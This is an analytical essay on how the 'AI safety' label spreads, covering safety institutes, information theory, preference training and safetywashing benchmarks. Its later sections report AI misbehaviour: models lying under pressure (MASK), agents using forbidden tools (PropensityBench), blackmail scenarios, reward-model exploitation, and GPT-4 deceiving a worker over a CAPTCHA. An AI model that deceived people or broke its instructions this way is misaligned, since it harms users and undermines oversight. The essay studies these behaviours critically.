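In practice, the choice of whom to survey can narrow a label as much as its definition does. The current OECD definition of R&D explicitly allows for research by individuals. NCSES describes two main American business surveys, one that covers companies with at least ten employees and another that asks about R&D in companies with one to nine. An inventor with no employees could meet every part of the definition and still be missing from both.

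### The changing scope of "AI safety" in government

A government that opens an institute for AI safety has to turn a contested label into a list of things for its staff to study. The British government had included societal harms in its broad list for the 2023 summit, and in 2024 its AI Safety Institute explained in detail what it meant by them. Fearnley and Habli quote a list that includes a system's psychological effects, its ability to manipulate people, its influence on democracy, and "biased outputs and reasoning". With this list, the institute could hire specialists in psychology or discrimination without arguing each time that their subject was a safety problem.

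Fearnley and Habli also quote a different definition from the European Network for AI Safety, which in 2023 described its subject as protecting humanity from uncontrollable AI and included nuclear war and cyberwarfare among the possible dangers. Research on biased hiring software would fit easily into the British institute's list but would be hard to place under the European network's description.

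By 2025 the British government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. "Security" can be a narrower word than "safety". Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose using "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for protection against deliberate attacks. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a bad connection. A simple check can reveal that noise has changed the message, but stopping someone who alters the message and recalculates the check to match requires a different set of tools, those of cryptography.

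If the institute followed this distinction strictly, it would have to drop most of its 2024 list. A biased medical program would be a safety problem, because nobody intended the harm. A machine that escaped human control because its designers had given it the wrong goal would also be one, although this was one of the dangers the summit was about. The institute would keep problems such as hackers stealing a model or tricking a chatbot into writing malicious code.

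But governments usually use "security" more broadly, to include national security, which could cover an uncontrollable AI system as well as a terrorist using a chatbot. Biased hiring software would be harder to justify under that meaning. The new name therefore suggests that the institute moved away from work on discrimination, but not that it moved away from work on loss of control.

The name also can't show how much the institute's work changed. Researchers testing whether chatbots could manipulate voters might continue the same experiments and only relabel them as protecting elections from hostile states. Or the institute might redirect its work by closing the project and moving the staff to research on cyberattacks. The best evidence would be the tests it ran and the people it hired before and after the name change.

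Renaming a national institute doesn't settle what "safety" means internationally. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 International AI Safety Report covered malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, much of which counts as security under their definitions. They accept that a broad use of "safety" can be helpful in public debate, but worry that it leads people to choose the wrong tools for a particular risk.

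Laws can also leave the boundary open. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have banned certain manipulative systems that cause "physical or psychological harm". Fearnley and Habli note that the proposal did not define psychological harm, and that some legal scholars wanted it to include effects on general mental health. The final Act refers instead to "significant harm", so regulators and courts will have to decide how serious an effect on someone's mental health must be to count, using earlier rulings as a guide.

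An institution can limit this sort of drift by asking for more than a label, for example a "safety case", which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers in the British nuclear industry developed the safety case more than sixty years ago. A company that wrote one for a chatbot would have to say whether it had reduced the risk of bomb-making instructions, racist answers or emotional dependence, and for which users. People could still disagree about whether all of these belong under "safety", but they would know which risks the company claimed to have reduced.

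## How methods and citations carry a label into other fields

A label can spread without much help from funders or institutes. Researchers who borrow a method often borrow its name too, and if they cite a famous paper in their introduction, later readers may group their work with that paper. The label "information theory" spread this way in the 1950s, and the field's founder, Claude Shannon, publicly complained about it.

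### What Shannon measured

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, published *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The paper is about how to reproduce in one place a message selected in another.

Claude Shannon's measure of information depends on how uncertain the receiver is before the message arrives. If a source chooses symbols with known probabilities, the average information per symbol is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each symbol. Shannon called this quantity entropy. A fair coin produces one bit of information per toss, while a coin that lands heads 90% of the time produces only about 0.47 bits, because the receiver could usually have guessed the result. The measure ignores meaning, so two messages carry the same amount of information if the source was equally likely to send either.

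Shannon also proved, surprisingly, that a noisy line has a certain rate, called the channel's capacity, below which codes can make errors as rare as anyone likes without slowing the transmission any further. Sending every digit three times also reduces errors, but it takes three times as long.

Shannon's 1948 theory is the baseline here, although it wasn't the first to measure something called information. *What Is Information Theory a Theory Of?* (Kline, 2004) describes the statistician Ronald Fisher's earlier measure of how much a set of observations reveals about an unknown quantity, such as an average. British researchers used "information theory" for Shannon's work, Fisher's and several other theories. A 1955 symposium in London included papers on physiology, hearing and machine translation. David Slepian of Bell Laboratories, who attended, reported that the best definition of information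 theory he could get was "the sort of material on this program".

### Borrowing the words or the mathematics

Warren Weaver, who had coined the term "molecular biology" a decade earlier, helped popularize Shannon's theory. In 1949 he distinguished three problems in communication: whether the symbols arrive accurately, whether they convey the intended meaning, and whether that meaning affects what the receiver does. Shannon's theory dealt only with the first, but Weaver suggested that it was also, to a significant degree, a theory of the other two. Kline found that many researchers who wanted a theory of meaning relied on this passage.

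By 1955 information theory was spreading so fast that Louis de Rosa, who chaired the American radio engineers' group on the subject, asked its members whether they should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon (1956), in *The Bandwagon*, advised caution. He thought that many of his concepts would prove useful in other fields and that some results were already promising, but that applying them was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain". The claim that people decode messages in an ideal way, for instance, has to be tested in a wide range of experiments, because the mathematics can't show that it's true. Shannon feared that the field's popularity could collapse overnight once people noticed that a few exciting words didn't solve all their problems.

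Much of his editorial was about his own colleagues. He thought they had oversold the subject, and asked them to publish a few first-rate papers instead of many half-finished ones.

Peter Elias, an information theorist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made fun of both groups in *Two Famous Papers* (1958). He described two papers that he said people kept writing under different titles. The first was "Information Theory, Photosynthesis and Religion". Its author, an engineer or physicist, notices that words such as "noise", "code" and "entropy" can also describe psychology. He announces that he has given psychology a scientific basis and leaves the details to the psychologists. Elias suggested that the author instead spend several years working with a competent psychologist, which might lead him to important unsolved problems.

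In the second paper, a specialist starts with a difficult problem about radar signals, replaces it with an unrelated, easier one, and after much mathematics arrives at results that other people had published years before. The paper is clearly within the field, which shows that work can fit a label by any reasonable definition and still be of no use to anyone.

Kline's main example of borrowing is information science, the study of how to store and find documents. Calvin Mooers sold a filing system in which notches along the edges of each card recorded a document's subjects, and a machine sorted the cards by their notches. He gave each subject a random code and used equations modelled on Shannon's to calculate how many bits a card should hold and how often the machine would pick the wrong card. He knew that people looking for documents care about meaning, but he didn't claim his equations measured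 it.

Laurence Heilprin mostly borrowed the words of information theory. He was a physicist who became president of the American Documentation Institute, the field's professional society, and his talks were full of terms like "signal", "decoding" and "channel capacity". He said that the advance of knowledge amounted to producing negative entropy locally. That idea gives librarians no reason to do anything differently, though it may be an appealing way to think about education.

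Jack Belzer's work is harder to classify. He asked 70 people to judge from parts of a document, such as the abstract or the first paragraph, whether it was relevant to them. He put the probabilities into Shannon's equation and concluded that paragraphs were more informative than abstracts. He also claimed to have measured the "amount of meaningful information" in the whole document. As Kline points out, Shannon's measure applies to a choice among possible messages, not to the content of one message. Belzer applied the equation to something it doesn't measure, so checking that a borrower uses the mathematics isn't enough to show that it fits the borrower's problem.

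The useful results came mainly from work on coding, as one might expect if the mathematics mattered more than the vocabulary. Mooers's rivals built some of his ideas into more successful systems, and a data compression method that an information scientist proposed in the 1970s later became the basis for some of the compression used in personal computers. But most attempts between 1948 and 1970 produced little of use, including some that used the mathematics carefully. In 1981 Pranas Zunde, who had used Shannon's equations to design indexes, admitted that the theory had had little effect on information science.

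Shannon's colleague John Pierce was harsher about the early literature as a whole. In *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973), he called most papers published on the subject through 1950 "irrelevant to Shannon's work". Pierce greatly admired Shannon and judged the papers only against his theory, so a British researcher who had followed Fisher might have disagreed. But if Pierce was even roughly right, unrelated work made up most of the literature within two years, which was probably too soon for large grants or new institutes to be the cause.

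### Doable problems in cancer research

Psychologists who liked information theory still had to design their own experiments. Fujimura argues that oncogene research succeeded because it offered scientists in other fields both a theory of cancer and standard techniques for testing it.

According to the theory, normal cells contain genes that can turn into cancer genes. Its supporters said it could explain cancers that other researchers had attributed to viruses, chemicals, radiation or hormones. A radiation specialist could therefore take up the theory without deciding that her earlier work was wrong, and ask whether radiation causes cancer by damaging one of these genes.

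Biologists developed most of the techniques for cutting, copying and reading DNA in the 1970s. The techniques were difficult to use at first, but by the early 1980s there were manuals with step-by-step recipes, and laboratories could order the enzymes by post. Oncogene researchers sent out DNA samples for locating particular genes, and one laboratory sent so many that it had a technician doing nothing else. It eventually gave its stock to a non-profit collection, which charged other scientists only for maintenance and shipping.

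Together, the theory and the techniques gave scientists what Fujimura calls "doable" problems. A problem is doable if a laboratory has the skills, equipment and money to solve it, and other people will value the answer. One researcher told her his work had three steps: find the protein involved in turning cells cancerous, copy its gene, and read the gene's sequence. He said that this might not solve the cancer problem, but that one could always find money to sequence a gene. A new professor who needed results for a grant application had good reason to choose such a project over a deeper question that might take years.

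Existing laboratories reorganised their work around these problems. One senior scientist, who had studied how radiation turns cells cancerous, sent a student to a nearby laboratory to learn the DNA techniques so that they could test whether radiation altered the cells' own cancer genes or made it easier for a virus's cancer gene to enter the cells' DNA. He was still interested in radiation, but he had changed his questions and the skills he needed to answer them, not just the name of his work.

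In 1983 the director of the National Cancer Institute, Vincent DeVita, said that some work would have to go because the budget was unlikely to grow. The institute had already cut chemotherapy research by about 30% over six years. This looks like displacement by oncogene research, although DeVita said the cuts were for scientific reasons, and some of them probably came before the institute was spending much on oncogenes.

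DeVita told Fujimura that nobody in Congress understood "molecular genetics", but that he could get a politician's attention by saying, "you and I both have genes in us" that could cause cancer. He put the institute's 1984 spending on molecular genetics at $198 million, which included work by people who came across oncogenes while looking for something else. So he could use "oncogenes" to win support for a much broader programme, though many laboratories really were changing their work.

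Fujimura interviewed scientists and watched them work until 1986, and her evidence on why they joined is good. She leaves open whether combinations of theory and method matter as much in other fields.

### How preference training works

Something similar happened in AI with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it when they can recognise a good answer but can't write down a rule for producing one.

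People compare pairs of a model's outputs and say which they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives each output a score. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between the two outputs' scores. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if A is one point ahead and about 88% if it is two points ahead. The developers fit the reward model by finding scores that make people's actual choices as likely as possible.

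The developers then train the original model to produce outputs with high scores, with a penalty if its behaviour changes too much. The reward model only imitates human judgement, so without the penalty the original model might learn to produce strange outputs that get high scores but that no person would like.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced a way to train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. Once a model is fully trained with RLHF, developers can calculate an output's score from how much more likely the training has made it, apart from a constant shared by all answers to the same question. This constant cancels when they compare two answers, so they can train the model directly on pairs of outputs, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely.

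Suppose a chatbot originally gives a short answer 2% of the time and a long one 4%, and training changes both to 3%. The short answer is now 1.5 times as likely as before and the long one 0.75 times as likely, so the first ratio is twice the second. If the penalty setting is 1, these ratios imply a two-in-three chance that a person would choose the short answer. Training continues to adjust the model until such predictions fit people's choices as well as possible.

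Nothing in this procedure refers to safety. What the model learns depends on who compared the outputs and what they were asked to look for.

### From backflips to emojis

Some early research on preference training had a clear connection to safety. The introduction to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) connects the difficulty of specifying a goal to worries that AI systems' objectives might not match human values. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to define, from about 900 human comparisons of short video clips.

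Five years later, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) described how OpenAI used the method to make GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. This made preference training useful to anyone who wanted a better product.

Direct preference optimisation then made it easier to train models on human preferences, much as manuals and mail-order enzymes had made DNA techniques easier to use. Rafailov and colleagues' experiments with the method included getting a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Within months, Wallace and colleagues had adapted it to pictures in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), using 851,000 comparisons that other people had already collected. Someone with a different kind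 of model now had what Fujimura calls a doable problem, because they could look for a set of comparisons, run a known procedure and report whether people liked the results better.

The data also affect which questions researchers ask. Dönmez and Falenska found that the availability of preference data influences work on training models to satisfy people's preferences. Researchers doing this work usually take people's ratings as the standard of good behaviour and say little about the values or social norms behind them. A researcher with a million ratings can start training immediately, but might need much longer to decide whose ratings should count.

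Three recent papers show how varied the results are when judged against Soares's problem of getting very capable machines to pursue their operators' goals.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, the 2025 paper with the experiment on answer length, presents a method for pursuing one goal while keeping others within limits. Controlling the length of answers has little to do with Soares's aim. The paper does better on the consequence test, because a developer could use the same kind of method to make a model more helpful without letting it become more harmful. The label may have affected the choice of experiments, but it probably made little difference to the mathematics, since engineers have long had to improve one thing while keeping another within limits.

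The 2026 paper with the emojis, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, is about adapting a model to its users, so it also fails the aim test. On the consequence test, it could matter to people worried about advanced AI for two opposite reasons. A model that learns from its users' reactions might be easier to correct after its release, but it might also learn to tell people what they want to hear. On the counterfactual test, similar work would probably have appeared as "personalisation", because companies were adapting products to their customers' tastes long before anyone called this alignment.

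In *Flow-GRPO* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained an image generator with a form of reinforcement learning that researchers had earlier used to improve language models' mathematics. After training, the share of test images with the right objects in the right places rose from 63% to 95%, and accuracy at writing words inside pictures rose from 59% to 92%. In a third task, the only one with "alignment" in its name, the generator learned to make pictures that people would like. Drawing the right number of objects is arguably just as much a matter of doing what the user wants. The researchers seem to have used the word where the score came from human preferences rather than from a program that could check the answer.

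*Flow-GRPO* aims to produce better pictures, so it fails the aim test. It has a modest claim to pass the consequence test, because Liu and colleagues also checked whether the generator was getting higher scores by making uglier or less varied pictures, which is a small, visible case of a system satisfying its scoring program in a way its designers didn't intend. On the counterfactual test, the researchers needed the method to do these experiments, but they could have done exactly the same work without the word "alignment" by calling the third task "matching people's tastes".

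Preference training has spread differently from information theory. Heilprin took Shannon's words but little of the mathematics, whereas the image researchers use the mathematics of preference training correctly, but for another purpose. Their work also differs from that of the radiation scientist, who adopted a new theory of the disease he was already studying. An image researcher who adopts preference training changes how she improves her pictures, and may learn a good deal to do so, but her goal is still to make better pictures.

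### Citations, surveys and searches

An image researcher who has never claimed to work on alignment might cite Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper only to credit the people who developed the preference training method she uses. Someone writing a survey of alignment then finds her paper among those citing the 2017 paper and includes it in a chapter on preference training. Whoever writes the next survey takes search terms from that chapter, finds many more papers like hers, and describes image generation as a growing branch of alignment.

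Changing a survey's search terms can raise a method's apparent share of a field without any new research. Suppose a survey covers 100 papers on alignment, and 40 of them use preference training. The next team adds "preference" to its search terms and finds the same 100 papers, plus another 200 that use preference training for various purposes. After reading the abstracts, it keeps half of the new papers. Preference training now accounts for 140 of 200 papers, so its share has risen from 40% to 70%.

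Real surveys contain parts of this loop. Dönmez and Falenska's keywords included "feedback" and "reinforcement", which are common terms in preference training, so a paper could pass their first stage without using the word "alignment". They note that Kirk and colleagues used a similar procedure in a 2023 survey of learning from human feedback. Using similar procedures is normal because it makes surveys easier to compare, but it also means that the way one survey defines the field can influence the next one's search.

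Dönmez and Falenska limited the problem by testing their procedure on a sample of 100 papers before deciding how many keywords to require, and by having students read the papers the search found. But reading helps only if the readers agree on what they are looking for, and the students often disagreed at first.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's broad search found work on reliability, which they took as a strong reason to regard AI safety as an extension of older engineering practice. Their conclusion may be right, but the search gives little independent support for a broad idea of the field because it started from one.

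They also chose the examples for each type of risk by citation count. One example is "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", which they reasonably list under "lack of control enforcement". But a paper can collect thousands of citations because its method improves products, so a high count doesn't show that people used the method to control AI systems.

In *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations*, Moravcsik and Murugesan (1975) examined the references in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics. They judged about two fifths to be perfunctory, meaning that the reference mainly acknowledged earlier work in the area and the new article didn't really need it. If AI papers are similar, many that cite a founding text on alignment may owe little to it.

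In *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the claim that a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease also damages muscle in people with a particular muscle disease. He found 242 papers and 675 citations addressing it. Authors tended to ignore studies that cast doubt on the claim, and many repeated it without adding any data. In some cases, a hypothesis came to be accepted as fact only because later authors cited it as one. Greenberg found the same problems in successful grant applications.

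Neither study measured how labels spread. The first covered a small part of physics, where even a perfunctory reference was usually to something on a related topic, so its two-fifths figure doesn't imply that two fifths of the papers in a survey of alignment are misplaced. The second examined belief in a medical claim, which experiments could contradict, whereas no experiment can show that a paper isn't about alignment. Greenberg's work does make one part of the loop more plausible. Authors can repeat a description of earlier work without checking it, and "this is an alignment paper" is easy to repeat.

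A direct test would be to read how a random sample of the papers that cite the 2017 paper refer to it. Some will use its results or examine a problem with its method. Others will cite it once, in a list, to explain where preference training came from. If most of the papers in a survey's chapter on preference training belong to the second group, the survey probably counts users of a method as members of a research programme.

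### Does the method stay relevant?

People who borrow a method can reply that it doesn't lose its value when they use it for something else. James Perry, who worked on computerised searches of scientific literature, defended his field this way in 1957, after the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had criticised information scientists for misusing ideas from symbolic logic. Perry said that a "borrower takes nothing away from the lender", who can still use all his concepts.

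The reply is somewhat persuasive in AI. If chatbots and image generators both learn to exploit their reward models, that is stronger evidence of a general weakness in preference training than if only chatbots do. It is also cheaper and safer to study the weakness in image generators than in a system that controls a power station. Image researchers who work out how to prevent it might help people working on Soares's problem, even if they don't know his work.

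The help is limited, because people can usually see what's wrong with a picture. Part of Soares's problem is that a very capable machine might produce plans that nobody can properly judge. A person comparing two such plans could prefer the more dangerous one because its dangers are well hidden, and training on that preference would make the problem worse. Success with pictures or emojis is little evidence that a method would work on such plans.

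How useful an image-generation paper is to other fields also depends on what the researchers report. A paper that shows when the scoring program fails, and why, could be useful to people working on different systems. One that reports only that users liked the new pictures 10% better is mainly useful to people who make pictures. Both papers might use the same equations, cite the same founding text and have "alignment" in the title.

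## How benchmarks and company claims use the safety label

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Researchers use safety benchmarks to compare how truthful, unbiased or hard to misuse different models are. If a bigger model scores higher only because it knows more, its developer can accurately report a better safety score without doing any safety research. Critics call claims like this "safetywashing".

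### Where the word came from

*Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, takes its name from "greenwashing", in which a company misleadingly presents itself as good for the environment. The post's example is a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. The post predicted something similar in alignment, because as the field attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to present their projects as helping it.

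The author thought this had already begun. A new company planned to train language models to use every API in the world (an interface that lets one program use another), and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As the author understood the argument, the work would help with alignment because it involved collecting feedback about what people wanted, and because people often wish AI could do more for them. Both points apply to almost any useful AI product. But the author knew the company only from its website and admitted there might be more to the plan.

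*Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defined safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this isn't so. For example, a company might publicise its safety team but give it little power, or talk about "safety" when it means that its chatbot isn't biased or hateful.

A commenter objected to that last example, arguing that anyone can check a company's carbon emissions but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the word could become a "bludgeon" against people who favour a different approach. The post's author conceded this was a good point. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, reducing bias is safety work, and a company that describes it that way isn't misleading anyone.

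### Lies, exaggeration and overlap

Suppose a company trains a larger medical chatbot that makes 30% fewer mistakes, and announces a major advance in AI safety. The managers might know that the new model is also better at explaining how to make poisons and leave this out to please a regulator, which would be deliberate misdescription. Or the researchers might believe the announcement because they tested the model only for medical mistakes, in which case they have overstated their result.

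If the company said only that patients would now get fewer dangerous answers, it would be right. The improvement is a gain in both capability and safety. The model and its scores are the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from a benchmark which one applies.

In *Safetywashing*, which shares its title with the 2022 post, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the word for any case in which people mistake general improvements for safety research, whether or not anyone lied. They suggest three causes: companies want good publicity, researchers want grants, and people assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes must be about safety. They don't measure how common each cause is. Their main contribution is a way to check whether a safety benchmark mostly measures capability.

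### How the test works

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more than the others.

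Next they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. Models that do well on one general benchmark usually do well on the rest, so this sum serves as an overall capability score. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and, in a separate analysis, 78.3% among 27 base models, which haven't had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot.

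Finally, they arranged each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score. This correlation compares only how the models rank. It is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if they are exactly opposite. They repeated the calculation with the amount of computation used to train each model instead of its capability score.

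Here is an invented example with five models, two general benchmarks and three safety benchmarks.

| Model | Maths | General knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting misuse | Lacking weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.9 | 35 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −0.6 | 45 | 65 | 75 |
| C | 50 | 50 | −0.5 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 0.8 | 60 | 55 | 65 |
| E | 90 | 80 | 2.2 | 70 | 80 | 30 |

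The analysis always gives two positively correlated benchmarks equal weight, so a model's capability score is the sum of its two rescaled scores divided by √2. Model E's rescaled scores are 1.63 and 1.41, which gives a capability score of 2.2. The capability score captures 93% of the variation in maths and general knowledge scores.

For five models with no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6S/120, where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that B and C are swapped. Each is off by one rank, so S is 2 and the correlation is 90%. The correlation with capability is 10% for resisting misuse and −90% for lacking weapons knowledge.

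Five models are too few to rely on, because two random orderings of five models have a correlation of at least 90%, positive or negative, one time in 12.

### What Ren and colleagues found

These are some of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
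| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
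| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The first four safety benchmarks in the table correlate with capability at least as strongly as the general benchmarks correlate with each other, which is 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with capability.

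"Safetywashing" classes a benchmark's correlation with general capabilities as low if it is below 40%, so it counts MACHIAVELLI's −49.9% as low. But this is a moderately strong negative correlation, meaning that more capable models tended to behave worse. A company couldn't raise its score on such a benchmark just by training a bigger model, and might well lower it.

How researchers score a property can matter more than which property they choose. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a score that measures only calibration error had a 20.1% correlation.

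The Brier score adds a penalty for uncertainty to the calibration error. If a model is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If it is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one gets a lower, and therefore better, Brier score. A developer who reported that score as evidence of calibration would mostly be reporting accuracy.

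### What a correlation can't show

When a benchmark's scores correlate highly with general capability, a better score isn't by itself evidence of progress beyond what greater capability would bring. The property it measures can still be important, since patients benefit from a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues want "AI safety" to mean research goals that can be separated empirically from general capability. That is narrower than the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues, which was about preventing accidents. Under that agenda, a more capable system that caused fewer accidents would presumably count as progress.

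Ren and colleagues have a practical reason for their definition. If larger models will become more truthful anyway, safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that will remain or get worse. But this assumes the trend will continue, and trends can reverse. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they repeated more misconceptions, and scores started to rise with size only later.

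The test also compares different models rather than one model before and after a change. Companies that can afford to train very large models can also afford more safety training, which could produce a high correlation even if capability itself did not improve safety. To separate the effects of capability and safety training, researchers would have to vary the safety training while keeping the underlying model the same.

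Some of the benchmarks represent their research areas poorly. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a correlation of 77.7%, and Ren and colleagues treat this as evidence against scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI on tasks people can't easily check. But GPQA's creators wanted questions hard enough for realistic experiments on supervision, and a model's own score on them measures its knowledge of science rather than how well anyone supervised it.

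Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory "counterproductive" as a guide to safety research, but their evidence doesn't support that broad a conclusion. MT-Bench and the other alignment benchmark in their main analysis measure whether people like a chatbot's answers, which has little to do with Soares's worry about machines that outplan their operators. The results are a good reason not to treat popular chatbots as progress on his problem, but they don't show whether alignment theory is useful.

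A low correlation with general capability doesn't make a benchmark relevant to safety either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They tested R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and decide which ones were unsafe. (An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending emails.) The share of harmless records that a model correctly labeled harmless had a correlation of only 16% with its score on a general knowledge test. But a model that called every record harmless would get a perfect score on this measure.

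R-Judge's official score has the opposite weakness. It combines the share of a model's warnings that are correct with the share of unsafe records the model catches. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct because 52.7% of the test records are unsafe. It scores 0.69 out of 1, which beats five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored, even though those five could all tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

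Even a sound score may be weak evidence about harm outside the test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, using a broad definition of safety. It found that 81% tested only known, predefined risks and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms.

Yu and colleagues also show why refusal rates can mislead. One chatbot refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic language, but the estimated exposure is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. Exposure is higher for hate because people make such requests almost three times as often in real conversations, and the chatbot lets through more than twice as large a share of them.

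### Have the results held up?

Ren and colleagues studied models that are now old, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5. Later studies support parts of their account and complicate others.

A single score like Ren and colleagues' still seems to be a reasonable summary of general capability. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single component explained 79.4% of the variation in a recent set of scores for leading models.

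The closest thing to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which collected the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. Capability benchmarks mostly did. Benchmarks on bias, on refusing harmful requests and on detecting unsafe content often agreed only weakly with others on the same subject, and some pairs ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. Rankings on several kinds of safety benchmark, including ethics and bias, were more closely related to capability than to each other.

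Weak agreement isn't always a fault, since "bias" can refer to several different problems. But Desai and colleagues also found that whether two benchmarks both used a language model to grade written answers was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than whether they were presented as measuring the same thing. Some of what looks like a shared safety property may therefore come from a shared grading method.

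Results from tests of AI agents are less consistent. Across 20 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 60% between capability and success at simulated customer service tasks. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios was −44% across 21 models, but weakened to −16% when they expanded the group to 40. Two safety benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −64%, but this pattern disappeared across 18 models. The researchers ran each model only once per benchmark, so some of these correlations could change.

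*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, mentions several with early evidence that more capable agents misbehave more or are easier to attack. Such evidence needs checking because a benchmark can count incompetence as safety. AgentHarm, for example, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails gets a better safety score than one that succeeds. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score and was one of the weakest models on science questions.

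### Benchmarks that try to separate the two

Some researchers have designed benchmarks to keep capability out of the score. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this for honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. They put a model under pressure to make a false statement about some fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They also ask it about the same fact neutrally, several times, to find out what it believes. They count a lie only if the statement under pressure contradicts that belief, so a model that is sincerely wrong isn't counted as lying.

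Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but to lie more often under pressure. Part of the negative correlation could be an artefact of the scoring. The honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, and a model with no consistent belief can't be caught contradicting it, so weaker models may score higher partly because they know less.

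*PropensityBench* (2025) gives an agent a job and two tools, a permitted one and a harmful one that the instructions forbid. The permitted tool always fails, and the agent receives increasingly insistent messages telling it to finish. Using the forbidden tool requires no special knowledge, so a weak agent can misbehave as easily as a strong one. A good score is therefore better evidence of restraint than a good score on AgentHarm.

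### What developers report as safety

AI companies publish test results with their models, often in documents called system cards or technical reports. Researchers have criticised some companies for reporting one property under the name of another.

The MASK paper (Ren et al.) criticizes Anthropic for describing its honesty tests in 2023 as checking whether models were "providing accurate and factual information". By this description, a model can become more honest just by learning more facts. "Accuracy" would be a clearer word for this quality, which customers might reasonably care about more than sincerity.

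Google DeepMind's report on its Gemma models included results from BBQ, a bias benchmark, among its safety measures. Some BBQ questions can't be answered from the information given, and a model shows bias if it relies on a stereotype to answer them. The report also included scores on the other questions, whose answers are in the text, as safety measures. According to Ren and colleagues' 2024 paper, BBQ's creators added those questions mainly for comparison, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

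OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 described a case of deception, which is much closer to the concerns of the superintelligence researchers. The model tried to get a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, by pretending to be visually impaired. But a single case can't show how often a model deceives people or whether the next model deceives them less.

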